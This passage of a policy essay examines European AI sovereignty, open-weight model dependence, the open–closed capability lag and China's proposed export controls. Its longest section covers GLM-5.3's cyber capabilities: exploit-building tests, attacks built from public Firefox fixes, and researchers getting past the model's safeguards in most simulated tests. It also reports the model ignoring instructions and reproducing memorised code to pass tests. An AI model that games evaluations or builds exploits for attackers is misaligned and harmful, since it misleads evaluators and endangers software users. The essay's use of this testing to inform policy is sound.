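The programme also depends on someone continuing to publish good open models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* estimates that Chinese laboratories provide nearly all the up-to-date ones, with Nvidia's models an American exception. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

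In October 2026 China showed how that dependency could matter by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the thresholds as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters had to start registering at once, before the rules were final.

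The draft is milder than it first sounds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. Within a week, a state-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). China also cannot recall a model that Europeans have already downloaded. The risk is that new releases stop and Europe's substitute slowly falls behind. Governments can keep their own copies, and should do so anyway because Europeans get open models mostly through American-based platforms (CEPS, 2026).

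### Who is deterred, and from what

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that AI latency would bring deterrence as well as resilience, but the nuclear comparison gives little support for the claim about deterrence. In Fuhrmann's theory, a country close to building a nuclear weapon can deter an attacker because the attacker might end up facing a new nuclear power. If Washington cut Europe off and Europe responded by adapting an open-weight model, Washington would face a model that anyone could already download, which would hardly be a punishment.

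A substitute could still discourage a supplier from cutting off access by reducing what the supplier would gain. A supplier that threatens to withdraw its model can demand less from a customer who has a tolerable replacement. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. In the inequality used earlier for latent nuclear deterrence, a good substitute reduces *B*, the gain from attacking, while *C*, the harm the attacker suffers, stays small.

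Deterrence by denial only works on a government that wants to use access as leverage. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) attributes the June cut-off to the American administration's domestic cybersecurity concerns and says it did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. A European reserve model could not have deterred that decision, because Europe hardly figured in it. The better argument for having a reserve model is that it could have kept some services running.

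Restraint is central to nuclear latency but has almost no role in this view of AI latency. A state that keeps the option to build nuclear weapons can bargain by offering not to build them. Ward-Jackson and McBride want governments to adapt and use open models all the time, which leaves no unused option to bargain with. They also compare AI latency to industry's capacity to increase production in wartime, which is a closer analogy than Japan's plutonium.

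AI latency has one advantage over Japan's nuclear latency. Japan would need at least months to build a bomb, and the work would alarm China and North Korea throughout. A government that already had a tested model and the chips to run it could put it into use within days, and a military attack in response seems very unlikely.

It might face economic pressure instead. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that told governments they could not combine a US-led supply-chain pact with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. The letter was aimed mainly at a Chinese organisation, but its wording was broad enough to cover a European coalition.

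Europe could punish a cut-off by means other than AI latency. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Leicht would have Europe threaten to withhold these machines if the United States blocked a European attempt to reach the frontier. Brookings advises against using such dependencies to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation that Europe is trying to avoid.

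### Whether the capacity lasts

Plutonium can be stored for decades, but the parts of an AI capability age at different speeds. Model weights do not wear out, but they become less useful as competitors and attackers get better models. Chips fail or become uneconomic to run, and data about laws, prices and medicines goes out of date. Skilled staff are probably the hardest part to retain, since engineers with no models to train will leave for companies that are training them.

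Ward-Jackson and McBride propose keeping the staff, data and chips in use. In their plan, the engineers who would build the emergency model spend ordinary years adapting models for European businesses and governments. This should work for the staff and the data, but it works less well for chips, because chips already in use are not spare in an emergency.

Running a substitute model could require far more chips than adapting it. To take invented figures, if two million people wanted to use the model at the busiest moment and one chip could serve fifty of them, the country would need 40,000 chips. Adapting the SEA-LION model took 32. A government could reduce the total by reserving the model for essential services, but it would have to choose those services beforehand and have the right to interrupt other users. The proposal therefore puts a little too much emphasis on computing power for training,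 because the computing power to run a model would matter more in the first weeks of a cut-off.

### Leicht's case that only the frontier counts

Leicht thinks importing American AI is the best course under normal conditions. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cut-off, he argues that a country would need its own frontier model if such models gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally could rely on the United States for access.

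No middle power (a country with substantial resources but well behind the United States and China) could afford this alone. Leicht imagines a project led by the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join, costing about $500 billion over four years. He calls the figures guesses and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
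|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they would give up | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting and taking over computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI programming agents | 3 |

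He expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and perhaps a frontier model within two years of the launch. In an interview with Reed (2026), he estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price.

Leicht objects to cheaper plans and sees little strategic reason to pay for a national company that stays a few months behind the frontier, whether or not the United States withholds its best models. If it withholds them and they are essential, a second-rate European model will not help much. Such a model will also be harder to make, because Europeans cannot distil or even study a model they never see, while American laboratories use their best models to speed up their own research. If the United States does not withhold them, Europe can buy better models than it could make.

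This is a good argument against spending heavily on such a company in the hope of independence. It is a weaker argument against a modest reserve, because a government has to decide before it knows which of the two cases it will face. The June cut-off also fell between them, because it was sudden but temporary. A tax office that lost its AI system for that period would have benefited from having an older one.

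Leicht concedes part of this. He told Reed that a few months' lead may matter little when a new material takes 24 months to reach production. In *Import Imperatives* he suggests Mistral as a joint European fallback. But in cyber defence, where attackers may have nearly the best models available, a country with an older one could be in serious trouble. The disagreement is largely about how many important tasks resemble cyber defence rather than the tax office. *Europe 2031*, a scenario, also assumes that there is no cheap route to the frontier. Kaltheuner criticises its recommendations and argues that its reasoning rests on a chain of uncertain assumptions.

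Latency's supporters should take another of Leicht's complaints more seriously. A weak national project can make ministers complacent, because they can answer any problem by saying the project is dealing with it. Ministers may also push offices and firms to use the project's inferior products. Ward-Jackson and McBride's promise of government purchases could easily turn into such pressure, even though they want governments to switch suppliers freely.

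Supporters of latency have a strong reply to Leicht, because his own plan would depend on the government whose unreliability is the reason for the project. It would need American chips throughout and American programming agents at the start. Leicht admits this, which is why he wants the threat over chipmaking machines. He also expects that no group of governments will pay for the project.

### Spreading the risk

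In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper to which Ward-Jackson contributed, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) give priority to access to foreign frontier models. They think that failing to use the best systems is itself a threat to a country's independence. As a fallback, they recommend smaller open-weight models for local needs and some domestic computing power for services such as health care and national security, but they warn that governments often exaggerate how much computing power they need. The AI latency proposal builds on this fallback by adding an institution to maintain it and a trigger for activating it.

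Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge. Hedging here means spreading reliance across several suppliers. It differs from the nuclear hedging described earlier because a country could do it without being able to build a model. Chatham House thinks it suits technically strong countries such as Japan and Singapore, but warns that combining American, Chinese and European systems is expensive and may make the US, China and Europe suspicious.

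Using several suppliers also offers less protection if they are all subject to the same government. The June order covered one American company, but another order could cover them all. Chatham House's other advice is closer to AI latency. It recommends that governments set money aside and negotiate with alternative suppliers before a crisis, so that they could replace a supplier quickly.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", under which countries share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, and keep control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. They would also keep open-weight models as a fallback and hold joint stocks of chips. The aims are modest, but the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, not far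 from Leicht's figure. Brookings admits that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It hopes to cover some of the gap with binding government orders, since EU public authorities already buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year.

Ward-Jackson and McBride do not estimate the cost of AI latency. SEA-LION's figures suggest that keeping a team able to adapt models is cheap, and that most of the cost would be for chips held ready to run a model for a whole country. A finance ministry will find it hard to justify spending on those chips in any year when the American models are working.

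## The view that AI capability will spread to every advanced economy

Ward-Jackson and McBride want governments to pay to keep a usable AI capability within reach. On a more sweeping view, whatever governments do, any rich country will be able to get a model as capable as today's best, probably within a year or two and perhaps within months.

The claim that AI capability will spread is about fixed levels of performance. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, gives the clearest version of the reasoning in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that training the best model in the world costs more every year, but matching any particular level of performance becomes much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A government that wants to know who is ahead can therefore watch a few enormous projects,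 but one that is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, will have more people to watch every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear technology worked this way, with a small bomb needing less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors could track the large plants at first, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, a bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, this physical bottleneck has made nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable, though only with enormous effort, including diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation.

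AI capability can spread because training or running a model gets cheaper, or because someone publishes a model's weights and others no longer have to train their own.

### Cheaper training

Better model designs, cleaner data and more effective training methods let developers reach the same performance with less training compute, a trend called algorithmic progress. By one estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about three a year. Another estimate is about six, and the highest is between 16 and 60.

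The estimates differ in large part because they measure different things. The factor of three comes from comparing how well language models from different years predict text. The factor of six uses scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of tasks such as programming and mathematics, so it also captures later stages of training that make a model more useful without making it much better at predicting text. The range of 16 to 60 is based on whichever model reaches a given score with the least compute, so it includes every shortcut open to a follower, such as distillation from a stronger model that somebody else paid to train.

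If a training run costs *C* today and the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, matching it after *t* years costs *C* / *r*^*t*, as long as chip prices stay the same. For a run that costs $100 million, the estimates give very different results:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time for the cost to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 years |
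| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.1 years |

Nobody should extend the bottom row very far, since one more year would bring the cost down to about $460.

Data from the research organisation Epoch AI suggest where such large numbers come from. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates the training compute of some models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 and took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, an update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the compute.

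The contrast is even greater between Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is only roughly right, training methods surely did not improve enough in under seven months to explain the gap. xAI probably used far more compute than Grok 4's score required, so some of the apparent progress in training methods comes from that excess.

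The difference may not matter to a country trying to catch up, because it can copy the frugal developer. But all these sums cover only the final training run. The country would also have to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, and those costs may not fall at the same rate.

### Cheaper running

The cost of running a model of a given quality has also fallen quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro is an open-weight model that came out five months after Opus 4.5 and did about as well on the institute's shorter tests. The savings were smaller with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17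 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which depend on how much a company wants customers as well as on what its model costs to run.

Some models run on equipment that people already have at home. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports that, in August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching the frontier within a year. Toner was a little more cautious a few months earlier, writing that the move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip often took only a couple of years.

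The best open-weight models are much too big for a gaming chip. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even if each parameter took half a byte, the model would fill 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a high-end gaming card. It needs a server with several data-centre chips. Most households can't afford such a server, but any advanced economy has universities, companies and ministries that can buy or rent one.

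### Downloading a model

AI capability spreads fastest through published weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify it for almost any purpose. The main question is then how long it will take for an open-weight model to match today's best closed one.

Open models used to take longer to catch up with closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. Most recent estimates of the lag are well under a year. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives four to eight months, based on outside data. Researchers have studied hacking ability most closely. Barry's October 2026 analysis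 for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General capability | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
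| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

It is hard to see a trend in these figures. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's general lag grew by a month. The methods also differ too much for the figures to be treated as a single series.

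AI capability also spreads well beyond advanced economies. Within an hour of its release, an open-weight model can reach more countries than the 33 on Fuhrmann's list, and criminals as well as governments can have copies.

### How to measure the lag

Epoch AI based its four-month figure on the lag between open-weight and closed models on each day of the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

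Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, which is a generous standard. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

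A six-month lag also fits the gap in points better. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

An open model can also match a closed model within months and still score well below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index, on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The nine-point gap matters more than the lag if the threshold rises as the best models improve, but less if the threshold is fixed.

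Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate is too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

Journalists can make the gap look even smaller. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself. But on AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6, a model from February. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

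Memorised answers can also inflate test scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, a security company that planted flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code despite explicit instructions not to. Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memorised code, so the problem casts doubt on all such scores and doesn't necessarily mean that the gap between open and closed models is wider.

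AISI ran its own tests, which avoid some of these problems. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them through simulated company networks in which an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the longer attacks. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warned that its results cover only hacking and support no conclusions about other capabilities. The gap in drug design, for example, could be much larger or smaller.

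### The lag as time to prepare

If dangerous capabilities are going to spread, the lag gives defenders a limited period in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner calls this an "adaptation buffer". Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued more generally, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so governments should also work to reduce the harm from whatever spreads.

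Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. But she argues that enforcing these controls would become more invasive and less effective every year as the capability got cheaper. She is equally critical of supporters of open release who make this point and then stop, because the danger remains.

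Her suggestions for using the time are not limited to countering bad AI with good AI. Governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, and plan how an economy would recover from a large attack. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. To lengthen the buffer, she also supports delaying open releases of new capabilities and improving forecasting so that preparation starts before the first dangerous model exists.

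Toner names several limits to the idea. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Several threats could also arrive at once, and if AI advances that fast, she does not "particularly like our chances". She does not apply the argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

The measured lags are a problem for her proposal. In 2025 she expected open equivalents of frontier models to follow after "months or years". A software company can do a lot in six months, but a hospital group may need longer just to choose a new computer system, and developing a new vaccine usually takes years.

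### One capability, from April to October 2026

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's makers never intended, such as reading a stranger's files. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits without any human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

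It was unclear whether an open-weight model would soon catch up. In July AISI noted that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. It added that it could not predict from its figures on how far open-weight models lagged whether they would make the same jumps. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later.

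Kumari (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's tests in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On a benchmark built from flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On one internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

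Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but other testers also found a large advance. Help Net Security reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

On this evidence, the buffer lasted between four and five months. The leading models had improved in that time, so GLM-5.3, an open model, crossed a fixed threshold without catching the leader. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show it level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, scoring 54.4 per cent against 78.0.

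Z.ai got there without a new giant training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage that teaches a finished base model to do particular kinds of work. If that is right, a published model can be a few months of extra training away from an ability it lacked at release. A government that inspected GLM-5.2 in June and found it harmless would therefore have had little assurance that it would stay harmless after further training.

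Defenders used the time to find and fix flaws. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products and found 75 real vulnerabilities in a month, over seven times its usual number. The company said it had fixed them all. Its technology chief expected defenders to have three to five months before attackers had similar tools, which turned out to be a good guess. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software flaws had jumped after the Mythos announcement.

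But finding flaws faster is not enough to protect users, because each fix still has to reach them. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Working offline, the model built attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer if the user simply opened a web page.

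This makes the buffer harder to use, because the more flaws defenders find and fix, the more clues they publish for anyone with an open-weight model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, and the researchers think that may be too slow. Neither measure helps a machine that never gets updates, such as an old hospital scanner.

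Other results were more reassuring. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the team spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

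People who have studied that question disagree. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into it in July. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls that overstated and notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.

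Others doubt that the new models change much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. Epoch AI recounts the argument that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. But OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's users and block them, which nobody can do with a model on someone else's computer. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

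### If developers stop publishing

All the short lags depend on companies giving away models that are expensive to train, and the companies may stop doing so. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested the model with selected security partners, and China's draft export rules could allow the government to stop later releases.

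Those who expect capability to spread can reply that one willing publisher is enough. If Alibaba and Z.ai both closed their models, Moonshot or Nvidia could still release one. Every model already published would also remain available, which settles the question for a fixed threshold such as the exploit-building ability of GLM-5.3.

If every leading developer stopped publishing its models, a country would have to train its own and wait until the price came down. At the slowest rate in the table above, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $100 million after about two years. If the cost fell sixfold each year, the wait would be about 15 months. Many advanced economies could pay $100 million, but the wait may be longer than these estimates. Followers have learned a lot from published models and papers, so progress outside the leading companies would probably slow down without them.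 The capability would still spread, but over years instead of months.

### If they block distillation

American officials say that some Chinese developers have caught up by distilling American models without permission. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made this way appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but do not match their full performance. If so, these developers are further behind than they appear on those benchmarks, and American companies may be able to widen the gap by getting better at detecting distillation.

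Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, accepts that this was true a few months earlier but argues that it no longer consistently holds. He gives GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. GLM-5.3's results against Mythos Preview also support his argument, although they come from only a few tests.

Even if distillation from closed models were successfully blocked, developers could still distil from open-weight ones. They could never take the lead this way, but a country doesn't need the lead if it only wants to cross a fixed threshold. Blocking would matter most just after a breakthrough, when only closed models have the new capability, so it might add some months to the adaptation buffer.

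### A model without the skill or the chips

A downloaded model is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it to do. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and each of their Firefox attacks cost $1,000, but only after they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests. In another test that Kumari describes, Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It built an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. The cost was low partly because the task was easier than attacking the current version of Chrome, and partly because the researchers knew where to direct the model.

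Simulated attacks can also make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. AISI's test networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even there, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

This objection is fairly weak for advanced economies. They have security agencies, universities and software companies whose staff could use such a model, and expertise gained with one open model mostly carries over to the next. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that every small criminal group will soon be able to hack as well as a state.

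The shortage of chips is more serious, but it affects some uses much more than others. Searching software for flaws takes only a few servers, whether a government is checking its own or an attacker is checking someone else's. Running the same model for every school, clinic and tax office would take far more, as would Europe's proposed substitute. A country could therefore face the dangers of a new capability within months of it appearing in a closed model, but wait years for most of the benefits.

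## The view that most states will stay far from the frontier

People who expect most states to stay far behind point out that building a leading AI model takes a huge number of chips working together, and that a few American companies own most of the world's supply. They can accept that any given level of capability gets cheaper every year, because the leading companies benefit from the same savings and have many more chips. By the time another country reaches today's frontier, the leaders will probably be well beyond it.

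### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone. Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so went to the rest of the world.

An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered large clusters of chips instead of shipments. It put the United States at about 75 per cent of total performance in March 2025 and China at about 15 per cent. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI. The Tony Blair Institute gave Britain 3 per cent of global computing power, according to UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns*. The Chinese figures need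 extra caution, since so little is public that the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

Many countries have almost no computing capacity for AI. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of cloud data centres that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that is mostly limited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

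The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The newsletter is a weak source, but Epoch's figures on ownership support the same conclusion.

### Who controls them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead of location. By its count, Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent.

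| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by the country where chips ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of large clusters by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Computing power by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% |

The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the highest estimate is less than a third of what Google owns.

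It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 these made up about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models. In April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, so its estimates are rough. Nearly all the rented capacity that Epoch tracks is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese companies are probably using these chips, but a map of chips by location would make Malaysia look like an AI power.

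The United States also has some control over them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. An American company may therefore find it easier than a Malaysian one to build a data centre in Malaysia.

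Even without export controls, a government can have influence over a data centre in another country through the company that owns it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that governments can claim authority over sites run by companies from their country. A country that owns its chips can still depend on their supplier. Brookings warns that Japan's Noetra cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because it will use Nvidia's chips.

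European governments are spending far less than the American companies. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money in the hope of attracting at least €20 billion from investors. The combined €30 billion would be about a twentieth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026 alone. A larger budget would not close the gap quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add AI computing power, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

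Catching up is hard even for China, which has a large chip industry. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI can spread while the leaders stay ahead. They start with the amount of money a developer spends on training compute. How good a model this buys depends on the price of chips and on how well the training methods use them. If *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance, then

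performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Cheaper chips and better methods each have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, and whoever was already spending the most gets the best one.

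Suppose a giant company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each spend a constant amount. The giant is the first to train a model with some new ability, such as finding flaws in software. A few years later the firm can do it, and eventually the individual can too, but by then the giant's models have abilities that neither of the others can afford. Pilz and colleagues think the real gap is wider than in this example, because the leaders increase their spending faster, keep some discoveries secret and in some cases design their own chips.

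Later evidence supports both effects. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, and separated the contribution of training compute from that of better methods. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute needed to score 15 per cent, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

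Mertens and colleagues probably overstate how fast the frontier moved. They find that the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, but they start from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was weaker than OpenAI's already released GPT-4. A mathematics test gave a similar but weaker result, with compute accounting for about three-quarters of frontier performance. It is still clear enough that better methods matter most to developers trying to reach an old level of performance with less compute, while the leaders gain mainly by using more.

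### How long a training run would take

A simple calculation shows what these effects mean for a state with a limited number of chips:

time to train = training compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

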